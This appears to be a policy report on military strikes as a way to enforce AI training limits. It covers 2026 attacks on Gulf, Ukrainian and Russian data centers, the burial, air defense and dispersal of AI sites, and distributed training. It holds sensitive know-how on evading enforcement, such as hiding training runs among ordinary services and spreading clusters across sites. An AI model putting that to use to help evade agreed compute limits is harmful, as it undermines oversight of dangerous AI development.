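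The "nine months to a year" is the time Iran would need to build a bomb after the strikes, not the length of the delay. Before the strikes, US agencies had put that time at three to six months, so the strikes added three to nine months. That is closer to the leaked assessment than to anything Trump has claimed. It is also a little unclear whether the estimate is for a finished weapon or only for enough material to make one, because Israel Hayom's summary switches between the two. The Arms Control Association's "weeks" covers only the material, after which Iran would still have to build the bomb.

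The estimate was still nine months to a year in May 2026, after ten months and a second war. The second round of strikes changed little because it did not concentrate on nuclear targets or remove the uranium, and Iran apparently did not use the ten months to move toward a bomb. The estimate is the time Iran would need after deciding to build one, so it can stay the same indefinitely.

### What has kept Iran from rebuilding

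The best argument for the strikes is that Iran has no enrichment plant known to be running, cannot make new uranium gas to feed one, and has shown little sign of repairing the damage. The Jerusalem Post's sources consider the setback greater in many ways than the pauses of 2003 to 2007 and 2015 to 2018, when Iran froze much of its program under diplomatic pressure. That is convincing as far as the machinery is concerned, but the 2015 nuclear deal barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67%, and from 2016 inspectors were there to check. Iran now has uranium enriched to 60%, and no one is checking. Under the deal, Iran would have needed more time to build a bomb, and the world would have had a much better chance of detecting the attempt.

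Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations told The New York Times that "the capability is largely still there". This goes too far if it includes the plants, but it fairly describes the uranium and the expertise, which matter most to a government that wants a few bombs quickly. The hardest thing to judge is whether Iran's government wants them. The IAEA has said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program, but Grossi warned in March 2026 that the war might convince some factions that they need a nuclear weapon. Saddam drew that conclusion within months of the strike on Osirak, and outsiders learned of it ten years later.

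So far, Iran's restraint has delayed its nuclear program more than the damage from the strikes has. Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies suggests that Iran's leaders held back from rebuilding for fear of another war, and sanctions may also have contributed. If fear is the main reason, the delay will last only while Iran believes that Israel and the United States are watching and would strike again, as they have already done once. They would have to keep watching and stay ready to strike for as long as the uranium is in Iran, and with no inspectors there, they would have to detect any renewed work toward a weapon from a distance.

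## What happened to data centers struck in 2026

Iran had built its enrichment plants underground and inside mountains to protect them from attack. The data centers that drones and missiles hit in 2026 were ordinary commercial buildings whose owners had prepared for equipment failures and power cuts but not for war. Several were still out of service weeks or months later, and at least two will probably never reopen. But much of the data survived because customers had copies elsewhere, and Russia's most important AI machines may have survived too.

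### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Early on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second war on Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates. In Bahrain, a nearby strike damaged a third. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing and storage to other businesses. AWS first reported connectivity and power problems, then confirmed within days that drones had caused them, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*.

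AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate data centers with their own power, cooling and network equipment. A customer that spreads its work over two zones can carry on if one fails. In the UAE, the drones hit two of the three zones. The third kept running, but the damage indirectly affected some services there, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. About 60 AWS services in the UAE and Bahrain had problems.

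On 30 April, AWS said that restoring its UAE region would take several months. It had stopped billing customers there, and its status page still listed 37 services as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). A second zone in Bahrain also failed in April, taking the whole Bahrain region offline.

*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 15 September AWS gave up on data it could not restore because customers had kept it only in the Bahrain region or only in one zone of the UAE region. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones, so by then it counted all three as affected. In late October it had still not restored service in Bahrain or in parts of the UAE, according to *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (EnterpriseAM,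 2026). It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

More than one near miss caused the loss in Bahrain. AWS said the damage there had spread over several zones and exceeded what its backup design could withstand. Cruise missiles also hit the Bahrain site some months after the first strikes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, and Iranian state media claimed the missiles had destroyed it. The UAE is probably better evidence of what a single night of drone strikes can do.

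Most customers lost much less than AWS did. They restarted operations in other regions from backups or by copying data they could still reach. An AI developer could do the same with saved weights.

It was unclear at first whether Iran had aimed at AWS, as Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) noted. Later Iranian statements suggest that Iran would target AWS deliberately. In late March the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies as potential targets, including large American technology firms. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened anyone in the region who gave money, land or energy to AI and data companies "aiding invasions or killing children". A commentary by the Iranian news agency Mehr called the strikes deliberate and argued that a data center that serves both military and economic purposes loses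 its protection as a civilian facility.

The threats also have an economic purpose. At the end of November, Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said that attacks on US-linked data centers could set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century", according to *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026). EnterpriseAM nonetheless found no broad stoppages in construction across more than $100 billion of new AI projects in the Gulf, although insurance had become much more expensive and the UAE was considering spreading out its largest campus.

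### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centers

Russia damaged a data center in Kyiv in July 2026 and began a sustained campaign against data centers on 23 September. Anatolii Frolenkov of the internet exchange 1-IX says in Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest target* that Russia has been taking out this infrastructure systematically since September. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* reports that by early October the strikes had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies. The number of buildings hit may be lower, because some of the companies seem to have been tenants in data centers that others ran.

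Companies have described what happened at several of the sites. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) covers the late September strikes. EMPR's *Sberbank Data Center Attack Disrupts Services* reports the closure of Parkovy, a Kyiv convention center that houses a data center. The New Voice of Ukraine covers the two October cases in *Photos show aftermath after Russia destroys another data center in Kyiv* (2026) and *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

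| Date | Site | Damage | Effect on service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | Parkovy, Kyiv | Two hits in one day, critical damage to equipment | Complete shutdown announced on 1 October |
| About 23 September | Data center used by the web host MiroHost | Destruction, according to MiroHost's founder | None for the 90–95% of customers hosted abroad |
| 25 September | Datagroup, Kyiv | Some damage | None; backup sites took over |
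| 26 September | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Extent not known | Shutdown; several TV channels interrupted |
| Confirmed 1 October | dline.ua, Kyiv | Destruction | Not known |
| 19 October | A Datagroup data center | Destruction of all equipment by a ballistic missile | Restoration impossible, according to Datagroup |

Whether services kept running after a strike depended at least as much on the company's other sites as on the state of the building. Datagroup kept its services running after the September strike because it could run them elsewhere, while Cosmonova had to shut down. Frolenkov recommends duplicate equipment and sites outside Ukraine, but many providers cannot afford them. He still thinks cutting off the whole country would be extremely hard.

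Russia gave military reasons for the strikes. Its defense ministry said that two of the first targets, New-Telco and United DC, had handled traffic or data for Ukraine's defense ministry and security agencies. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, it made a similar claim about De Novo, another Kyiv data center (*Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military*, 2026). Kyiv Independent could not verify the claims about the first two, and Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called the sites critical civilian infrastructure. On 27 September, Russia's defense ministry posted a picture of a drone with the words "Digital detox" and "Mandatory!", which weakened its case by suggesting that it at least welcomed cutting off ordinary users.

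### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte

Ukraine replied in October with strikes on three Yandex sites. On 8 October a drone attack set fire to the company's data center at Sasovo, one of its five large ones, and Yandex shut it down. The company said that day that it could not confirm whether the equipment could be restored, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia’s Yandex says unclear whether data centre can be restored* (2026). On 9 October drones hit a second site, in the Kaluga region, where Yandex said several modules were "completely disabled". A third strike, on the night of 10–11 October, stopped all work at Yandex's data center in the Vladimir region.

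Some accounts differ by a day on the dates of these strikes. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* dates the Kaluga strike to the 8th and the Sasovo strike to the 9th. That order is probably wrong, because Yandex was already making statements about Sasovo on the 8th.

The first strike may have been aimed at a factory. The Sasovo data center stands on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool maker that supplies Russia's defense industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* does not establish whether the target was the factory, the data center or both. Yandex is the likelier target, given President Zelensky's remark that day about answering attacks on Ukrainian data centers in kind and the two strikes that followed.

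Yandex coped fairly well at first. After the Sasovo strike, it said its main consumer services were unaffected, although users reported trouble with its mail, file storage and payments. A source familiar with its systems told the Russian news site The Bell that Yandex could lose one data center without critical consequences, but that losing three could endanger its core services. By 14 October, Yandex was still restoring services and had sharply reduced their features, according to Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026). Mediasat said rebuilding the sites, including buying and installing new equipment, could take up to six months if they were not attacked again.

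The next target, on 14 October, was a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, is building at Balakovo on the Volga. The bank confirmed the attack but said all its services were running normally. Meduza's *Users start reporting outages in Sberbank services after Ukrainian drone attack* (2026) reported a sharp rise in complaints from Moscow, St. Petersburg and other regions. Analysts cited by EMPR say the first phase of the data center was already operating, so the strike could have caused the outages. But EMPR also reported trouble that day at many unrelated companies, so the outages may have had another cause. Mediasat values the project at 30 billion rubles with completion in 2027, while EMPR values it at 122 billion with completion in 2030.

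On 18 October drones struck a data center in the Leningrad region owned by VK, the company behind the social network VKontakte. VK said its services remained available as usual. Fire Point, which made the drones, claimed serious damage and said the site held more than 20,000 servers. Both companies had an interest in how the damage was reported. The best independent evidence comes from the internet monitor NetBlocks, which measured VK's network connectivity at 56% of normal after the attack, according to Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike VK data center in Russia’s Leningrad region* (2026). That figure is hard to reconcile with VK's statement.

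### Whether Yandex's AI machines survived

Yandex trains its AI models on three supercomputers built from Nvidia A100 accelerators. All three were in buildings that the strikes had shut down, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov at Sasovo and Galushkin at Vladimir.

T-invariant, a Russian-language science outlet, first reported that all three might be out of service. After a later investigation, summarized in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), it reported that soot had entered the servers and caused widespread short circuits, that cleaning could take up to half a year, and that replacing the damaged accelerators would take years because of sanctions. Tom's Hardware also thought the machines at Sasovo were unlikely to have survived, judging by the size of the fire.

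Yandex contradicted this on 26 October. It said that the attacks had damaged none of the three supercomputers, and that it had removed them from the old data centers and was setting them up at new sites, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА* (2026). It gave no date for switching them back on. Yandex also told the Russian business outlet RBC that it would keep using the supercomputers to train its large language models, the Russian edition of The Insider reported.

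No independent source has confirmed either account. Yandex has a motive to reassure customers and shareholders, and it could be counting machines that need a thorough cleaning as "undamaged". But the company was best placed to know the machines' condition, and its claim is plausible because a fire can wreck part of a large building and spare the rest. T-invariant's first report seems to have been based mostly on where the machines were in the building.

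Either way, the strikes interrupted the work. Yandex said the machines were still out of use in late October, more than two weeks after the last strike. The interruption could be fairly short if the company is right, but if T-invariant is right, Russia's best-known AI developer has lost much of its training capacity for years. If Yandex is right, stopping a training program by force also looks harder, because the owner moved its accelerators within weeks and an attacker would have to find them again.

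### Why the damage lasted

Much of the damage from the drone strikes came after the explosions, from fire and the work of putting it out. AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. Local fire crews also shut off the mains and the backup generators while they worked, so even servers that the blast had missed lost power. T-invariant also reported soot damage at Yandex. Servers need clean air, steady power and constant cooling, and a fire can cut off all three in rooms the explosion didn't reach.

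AWS first focused on restoring its main storage and database services, because many of its other services cannot work without them. Its engineers could do only part of this work with software while the buildings were still damaged. Backup arrangements helped less than customers might have expected, because AWS and Yandex each lost several sites within days or weeks.

Replacing the equipment is especially hard in Russia because sanctions keep the country from buying Nvidia's accelerators openly. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations doesn't expect Russia to be able to replace the A100s easily. A specialist interviewed by T-invariant pointed to a worldwide backlog for chips and other components, which would slow even a buyer not under sanctions.

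Amazon is one of the world's biggest buyers of servers and is free to import them, so sanctions cannot explain why it had not restored its damaged Gulf regions after more than seven months. The continuing conflict is a better explanation. AWS warned in March that conditions would remain unpredictable, and it lost a second Bahrain zone the following month. It has little reason to rush new servers into a building that Iran is threatening to hit again. Its slow recovery is therefore partly a business decision, and a government determined to finish a forbidden model might rebuild faster.

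### The loss of civilian services

Most of the people who lost service had no connection with either side's military. After the first wave of strikes on Kyiv, about 100,000 households in and around the city had internet problems. Sybiha warned that this could interrupt the missile and drone alerts that people rely on to reach shelter.

In Russia, a state bus company near Moscow stopped selling tickets online, and the pizza chain Dodo could not take orders even in its restaurants. The websites of Pulkovo airport in St. Petersburg and several supermarket chains had trouble, and the state news agency RIA Novosti went offline for a time. Yandex users in Kazakhstan, Serbia, Belarus and Armenia also reported outages, so the strikes affected people in countries that were not at war with Ukraine.

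The attacks also killed and wounded people. A Russian drone that hit a data center in Kyiv's business district killed four people in the area, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*, which cites the BBC. Zelensky said two strikes on another Kyiv data center on 27 September wounded two children and an adult, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia hits Ukraine’s largest mobile provider, strikes data centres* (2026). The attack on Balakovo killed one person and damaged several apartment buildings, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026).

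Some of these losses would be smaller in a strike on a rogue data center. Datagroup and Cosmonova had their data centers in city office buildings, while a large AI campus usually stands on its own land. If a site were used only to train a model, striking it would not interrupt services such as bus ticket sales. But the owner could easily run ordinary services on the same site, to earn money or to make an attack more damaging to the attacker's reputation.

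### How far Yandex resembled a rogue data center

Chervonenkis, the most powerful of Yandex's machines, is the closest thing to a forbidden cluster that anyone has attacked. It runs at 21.5 petaflops (21.5 thousand trillion calculations a second) on the test used to rank supercomputers. That test uses very precise arithmetic, and its A100 chips are about 16 times faster with the less precise numbers used to train AI. At half of that higher speed, Chervonenkis would need about two months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft agreement's limit for a training run. It also has roughly 20 times the computing power the draft would allow in an unmonitored cluster.

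But it is small and old by the standards of today's leading developers. It was the 19th most powerful supercomputer in the world in 2021 and had fallen to 101st by June 2026. A modern 100-megawatt AI data center could do the same two months of training in about ten hours. Martin expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the worldwide AI race because Russia is far behind. He cites one estimate that it trails by three to five years, while Sberbank has put the gap at only six to nine months. No attack has yet hit a site that trains the most capable models, so there is no direct evidence of how well such a site would withstand an attack or how quickly its owner would recover.

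Yandex also did not separate training from its ordinary services. Valery Stromov, a Yandex executive, told Forbes in September that an automatic system lends servers to AI training in the evening, when fewer customers are using them. Because the same servers answer requests by day and train models at night, training would be harder to detect from the site's electricity use, and an attacker would have no separate training building to bomb.

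The attackers had an easier task than a coalition enforcing a ban would have. They were already at war, so they could strike the same company repeatedly, as Russia did with Datagroup, without justifying each attack as a new breach of the peace. Their aim was retaliation or disruption rather than stopping dangerous AI, so a few days of outages were enough and they didn't need to destroy the accelerators.

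A coalition would need stronger evidence that a strike had worked, because it would have to know whether the accelerators had survived and whether the owner had a copy of the weights elsewhere. When Yandex announced that it had moved its supercomputers, outsiders could not verify the claim. They had seen the fire at Sasovo, but they could not tell from it whether Yandex could still train a model.

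## How far AI facilities could be buried, defended or dispersed

After the strikes of 2026, governments and companies began looking for ways to keep data centers running under attack. They considered moving them underground, defending them against drones and missiles, and spreading their work over more sites. These measures suit a bank's records or a state's land registry fairly well, but they are harder to apply to training a large AI model, which needs an enormous amount of power at one site or very good links between several.

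### Power in and heat out

A centrifuge plant is easy to bury because it needs little from outside. The small plant Kemp described would run on a single diesel generator. Even a large diesel generator supplies only two or three megawatts, enough for roughly 20 modern AI server racks drawing about 120 kilowatts each.

The largest AI data center running in September 2026 was xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is close to the output of a large nuclear reactor, and supplying the site would take nearly 400 generators of about 2.4 megawatts each.

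Floor area is less of an obstacle. Kommersant's *Интеллект идет на свет* gives an estimate by Russia's National Rating Agency that a new liquid-cooled AI hall uses about 1.15 times as much electricity as its computers do. At that ratio, Colossus 2 could power nearly 7,000 modern racks, which would fill roughly three hectares, including aisles. Each of the two main underground halls at Natanz is about that size, so Iran has already buried enough floor space for the computers, though not for their transformers, pumps and cooling equipment.

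Heat is the main difficulty. Nearly all of the 946 megawatts turns into heat, and rock conducts heat far too slowly to absorb it. If the cooling stopped, the servers would overheat and shut down within minutes.

Air could not easily carry this much heat out of a mountain. If the air warmed by 15°C on its way through, the site would need over 50,000 cubic meters of it every second. That would take more than 50 tunnels the size of a road tunnel, with air moving through each at 10 meters a second. With water that warmed by 10°C, about 23 cubic meters a second would be enough, or an Olympic swimming pool every two minutes, and a few large pipes could carry it.

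But water only moves the heat to the surface, where it has to pass into the air, a river or the sea. The data center in Norway's Lefdal mine uses cold water from a fjord. A site in a dry mountain range would have to run large banks of fans or evaporate about 34,000 tonnes of water a day. Electricity has to come from the grid through a large substation, or from gas turbines, which need air and give off exhaust. An owner can bury the computers, but the cooling and power equipment for a gigawatt site would still show analysts where it was and roughly how big.

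Burial would therefore protect the accelerators better than it would keep them running. An attacker who could not reach the halls might still stop the training run by cutting off the power or cooling. Unlike centrifuges, accelerators normally survive a sudden loss of power, and the owner can resume training from the last saved weights once power returns. This is a considerable advantage for a country under sanctions, which may find transformers and pumps easier to replace than Nvidia's chips.

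How much burial helps also depends on the weapon. Maxim Lagutin, founder of the Russian consultancy B-152, said in the Moscow City News Agency's *Подземные ЦОД могут оказаться экономически нецелесообразными* that protection against drones would vary with the depth of the site and the type of drone. A few meters of earth and concrete may stop a drone, but American bunker-busters put Fordow out of action even though it was under a mountain.

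### The price of building underground

Most of the published figures come from Russia, where companies started planning underground sites after the October strikes. The Lithuanian report *„Turime lįsti po žeme“* on tv3.lt cites calculations by the consultancy iKS-Consulting, which put the cost of an ordinary data center at 1.2 to 1.3 billion rubles (about €11 million) per megawatt of computing equipment and the cost of an underground one at 30 to 40% more. An executive at the company Rental PRO attributed the difference to reinforcement, waterproofing, shaft ventilation, fire and evacuation systems, and hoists for lowering the equipment.

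At those rates, putting a site like Colossus 2 underground would add roughly €2.6 to €3.8 billion. Because the chips cost far more than the building, burial would add only about 10 to 15% to the total cost of a site like the first gigawatt of the UAE's AI campus, which is priced at $30 billion.

This is probably too low for a very large site. The figures are for Russian data centers, and Artyom Semenikhin, an independent expert quoted by tv3.lt, expects the underground ones to have just 5 to 10 megawatts each. Removing heat from a site nearly 100 times that size inside a mountain is a different engineering problem, and nobody has published a price for it. Existing underground sites give little guidance, since their owners mostly reused mines, caves and old bunkers.

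Time may also matter more than money. Lagutin said that data centers, unlike warehouses, already take years to build, and that building them underground would take even longer. He thought underground construction was realistic but probably not worth the cost. A developer racing its rivals would have good reason to agree, because accelerators lose much of their value within a few years and a delayed data center may open with old ones.

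Semenikhin forecasts that Russia could build 5 to 10 underground sites by 2031, with a combined 25 to 100 megawatts, if the attacks get worse. Russia's data centers had about 1,800 megawatts at the start of 2026 and may have 3,000 to 3,500 in five years, according to ServerNews' *NF Group*. Even 100 megawatts would be only about 3% of that projected capacity, and about a tenth of Colossus 2's. Another executive, Yevgeny Virtser, doubted that underground sites would catch on at all, because they are so difficult to build.

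In mid-October, Ilya Seredyuk, the governor of Russia's Kemerovo region, proposed putting data centers in worked-out open-pit mines, which he argued would save on construction and cooling. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes* reports that he also cited the pits' natural protection from air attack. A pit's walls would shield a building from the side, but not from a drone or missile coming from above.

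### Air defenses, location and backup power

Defending a data center above ground is cheaper and quicker than burying it, and an owner can do it at an existing site. In October 2026, Russia's Digital Development Ministry issued guidelines recommending that data centers be made harder to see from the air, structurally strengthened, and equipped with jammers and drone defenses. Roman Chustuzian, an investment director at the Russian firm KAMA FLOW, estimated that shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections would cost 5 to 10% of a site's price, according to TechRadar's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed*. He compared this with losing 87% of the site's value and months of work in a strike.

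If both his figures are right, the protection pays for itself when it lowers the chance of such a loss by about 6 to 11 percentage points. If the nets and shelters work, that is easy to achieve at a site near a war but hard at one that nobody is likely to attack. There is little public evidence yet of how they perform at a data center.

Air defense has to stop nearly everything, because one drone can start a fire that closes a whole site. If 20 drones attack and the defenders have a 90% chance of stopping each one, two get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 20 is 12%. With a 99% chance of stopping each drone, the chance of stopping all 20 rises to 82%. Ballistic missiles are harder to intercept than drones, and The New Voice of Ukraine reported that a single one destroyed all the equipment at a Datagroup site in October.

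These defenses are designed for the kind of attack Russia, Ukraine and Iran have carried out. A coalition enforcing a ban on AI training would probably have stealth aircraft and cruise missiles, and could attack the air defenses first. Interceptors around a data center in a small country might make such a strike harder without preventing it. In China or Russia, they would be part of a national air-defense system, and any attacker would have to treat them as a serious threat.

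The ministry's guidelines also show which data centers a government is likely to defend. The top tier covers strategic sites whose loss could disrupt key state functions for an hour or more. The middle tier covers sites that important regional or economic systems depend on, and the lowest covers corporate sites whose loss would not affect the state. A data center that only trained a commercial AI model would probably fall into the lowest tier, because losing it would not interrupt any public service. If a government had broken an agreement in order to build the model, it would presumably rank the data center much higher.

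A country can also protect data centers by building them far from the enemy. Serhiy Petrenko, a former head of Yandex Ukraine, estimates that about 80% of Russia's data centers are in and around Moscow, which Ukrainian drones can reach. Models can be trained elsewhere because, as Russia's National Rating Agency points out, training needs spare electricity more than it needs to be near customers. The agency expects almost two-thirds of the country's AI computing to take place outside Moscow and St. Petersburg by 2030. One 154-megawatt site is planned in the Irkutsk region, about 4,000 kilometers east of Moscow.

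Igor Dorofeev, who heads an association of Russian data-center companies, disagrees with the agency about Moscow and told Kommersant that the city's share would keep growing because the regions lack comparably large sites. And distance protects a site only against an attacker with limited range, whereas American B-2s flew from Missouri to strike Fordow.

Backup generators and spare cooling help when a strike misses the building but cuts off its supplies. They did not keep Amazon's sites in the Gulf running, because fire crews switched off the generators as well as the mains. A training site needs these backups less than a cloud provider does, because it has no customers waiting and can stop for a day while losing little except computing time.

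### The new plan for the UAE campus

The biggest change of plan since March 2026 is in the United Arab Emirates. The UAE and its American partners had meant to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single site in Abu Dhabi. In September, Reuters reported, citing six people familiar with the matter, that the country was revising that plan (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, in The Straits Times). Four of the six said the campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country, and that officials were considering air defenses and putting some of the buildings underground.

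Three of the sources said the new design included drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. Another expected blast-resistant concrete, backup power and extra cooling. Two said officials were considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The UAE is mostly flat desert but has mountains in the north and north-east.

Semafor's headline, *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026), goes further than the evidence. Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan, how much the changes would cost, or how long they would delay the project. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going ahead as planned and the details were under continuous review.

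The first phase of the UAE's planned 5-gigawatt campus, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, will probably stay where it is, with some added protection. It is slightly larger than Colossus 2, and its first 200 megawatts were due to start in 2026. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked. Even if the UAE divided the remaining 4 gigawatts equally among eight sites, each would have 500 megawatts, about half the capacity of the largest AI data center today. Eight sites would survive a night of strikes much better than a single campus would, but each would still be a very large target.

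### What Ukraine and Russia are doing

Ukraine has discussed moving data centers underground but has mostly taken other measures. UNN's *Around ten data centers were damaged in Kyiv in September* attributes that count to the prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi. At the end of the month he said that some systems should be underground, some in the cloud and some abroad, according to *«Верного решения нет»* from Life.ru, a Russian outlet with state funding. *Під землею, у хмарі та за кордоном*, from the Ukrainian outlet Delo.ua, also lists underground sites as one possible solution. There is no reliable public evidence that construction has started.

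Ukraine's government has set aside 518.3 million hryvnias, about $11.6 million, for separate reserve sites, servers, cloud services and backup systems, so that no state system has its main and reserve equipment in the same place (Костенко, 2026, *Понад 500 млн грн виділив Кабмін на державні резервні майданчики через обстріли*). That would pay for about one megawatt of new data center at Russian prices. The money can do a lot to protect registers and databases, which take up little space, but it would not pay for a spare AI training site.

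Ukraine has allowed state registers to move to foreign clouds since 2022. It also plans a data center abroad with diplomatic status, like Estonia's in Luxembourg, but has not chosen a country. Life.ru's *Украинские дата-центры массово «мигрируют» за рубеж* (2026) relays a Ukrainian newspaper's report that private companies are also moving equipment from Kyiv to the west of the country and abroad.

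Russia's government is pushing harder for burial. The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said companies should move their data centers underground rather than abroad, according to UA.News' *Russia plans to bury data centers underground due to attacks*. The state telecoms company Rostelecom is in talks with the mining company Nornickel about an underground site. A Rostelecom executive described burial as the last of three layers of protection, after keeping copies of the data at a reserve site and spreading computing over distant locations, according to CNews' *«Ростелеком» будет строить под землей дата-центры* (2026).

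Many Russian companies are looking for data center capacity abroad, especially in Kazakhstan, some only for backups. Spreading work over several sites requires spare machines, and Russia has few. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* reports that customers already occupy nearly 90% of Russia's cloud capacity. On 2 November President Putin ordered private data centers to reserve 10% of their capacity, which the state can requisition within 24 hours.

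### Why training ties the chips together

A web service can run separate copies in ten cities, each serving its own users. Training an AI model is harder to divide because all the accelerators adjust the same set of weights. Developers usually put a full copy of the model on each of many groups of chips. Each group processes its own share of the text and calculates how the weights should change. Before each update, the groups average these changes so that their copies don't diverge into different models.

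Chips within a group exchange data much more often, because they hold different parts of the model and need each other's partial results many times in each step. Light in an optical fiber takes about 10 milliseconds to make a round trip between sites 1,000 kilometers apart. That delay is negligible in a ten-second step if the sites exchange data only once, but with hundreds of exchanges one after another, the chips would spend much of the step waiting. Developers therefore usually keep each group on one site and send only the averaged changes over long distances.

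Sites that train a model together have to exchange large updates to its weights. Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion weights at two sites, and the computing for each step takes 10 seconds. At two bytes per weight, each site has to send one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, to the other at the end of the step. This takes 80 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits a second. If the chips wait for the transfer, they work for 10 seconds out of every 90.

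| Link between the sites | How often they exchange changes | Time per exchange | Share of time the chips work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | Every step | 80 seconds | 11% |
| 1 terabit a second | Every step | 8 seconds | 56% |
| 20 terabits a second | Every step | 0.4 seconds | 96% |
| 100 gigabits a second | Every 100 steps | 80 seconds | 93% |
| 100 gigabits a second, data compressed to a quarter | Every 100 steps | 20 seconds | 98% |

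So a developer can pay for faster links or exchange changes less often. A single pair of modern fibers can carry around 20 terabits a second, so getting a faster link mainly means laying or leasing fiber and buying the equipment at each end. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, and in November 2025 Microsoft said it had linked new AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fiber. A big reason for linking sites is that few places can supply enough electricity for one enormous campus.

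Exchanging changes less often costs little money but may harm the model, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and their average may be worse than a model trained as a single copy. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind used a method called DiLoCo to show that small models lost almost no quality when eight groups of chips exchanged changes only every 500 steps. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Charles and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 10 billion weights and found that its results improved relative to ordinary training as the models grew.

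In 2026 the method reached larger scales. Google DeepMind reported training a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Another project, Covenant-72B, used volunteers' machines and ordinary internet connections to train a 72-billion-weight model on about 1.1 trillion words and word fragments. That took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP by the standard formula of six calculations per weight per word or fragment, which is half the MIRI draft's limit for a legal training run.

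That result took roughly a thousandth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. Nobody has shown publicly that infrequent exchanges between sites work equally well for the largest models, so it is safer to assume that those need fast fiber. In 2025 Epoch AI judged that a 10-gigawatt training run could feasibly be spread over about two dozen sites, linked by a fiber network thousands of kilometers long. Each site would still need about 400 megawatts.

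Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining because it can work over slower links. In 2025, Prime Intellect used it to train a 32-billion-parameter model on computers around the world. As developers use more of their computing for reinforcement learning, splitting training across several sites becomes less of a disadvantage.

### Efficient and exposed, or slower and harder to destroy

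A single large site uses its chips and staff efficiently, but one successful strike can stop all of it. If the owner of a site like Colossus 2 divided it into 19 sites of 50 megawatts each, an attacker would have to find and hit all of them to stop the work, and destroying half would leave the owner working at about half speed. Dispersal would protect AI sites better than it protected Iran's nuclear program, because one AI site can take over another's work, while many of Iran's sites did different jobs.

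The protection from dispersal is far from complete. A 50-megawatt site needs 12 to 14 hectares of land, according to ServerNews, so it is hard to hide. Ukraine hit three of Yandex's sites within four days, which suggests that a handful of sites may not be enough if they are within range of a determined enemy. But a coalition that hoped to enforce a ban with one limited strike would be much closer to fighting a war if it had to hit 19 targets.

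The evidence from 2026 points toward dispersal more than burial. Owners under attack made copies, moved equipment and spread out their sites, while most underground projects are still proposals. The largest AI data centers remain above ground and exposed. That may start to change where owners expect an attack, judging by plans for the UAE, but those plans are not evidence that anyone can soon build a gigawatt data center underground.

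Smaller computing needs would make it easier for owners to protect their data centers. If those needs kept falling by two-thirds a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a training run that needs all 946 megawatts of Colossus 2 today would need about 105 megawatts in two years and 12 in four, even without better chips. Twelve megawatts is close to the size of the underground sites Semenikhin expects in Russia.

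Leading developers would still want giant sites to train more capable models. A training run that used all of Colossus 2 for six weeks would take about 11 years at a 10-megawatt site, so strikes could still threaten anyone trying to build the world's most powerful model. Strikes are much less suited to enforcing a limit as low as the 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft. A 10-megawatt site full of H100s is small enough to bury with today's methods and would pass that limit in about four days.

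## How much time destroying AI chips would buy

Destroying most of a country's AI chips would probably set back its AI development by a few months to a few years. The range is wide mainly because countries differ in how quickly they can get new chips.

### What a strike leaves behind

Bombs can destroy a data center's buildings, AI chips, transformers and cooling equipment, but most of what the owner needs to start again is usually somewhere else. Researchers seldom work next to the server halls, and their algorithms for building and training models exist in code, in papers and in their heads. The factories that make the chips are often in another country. The owner may also have chips at other sites, or be able to rent some.

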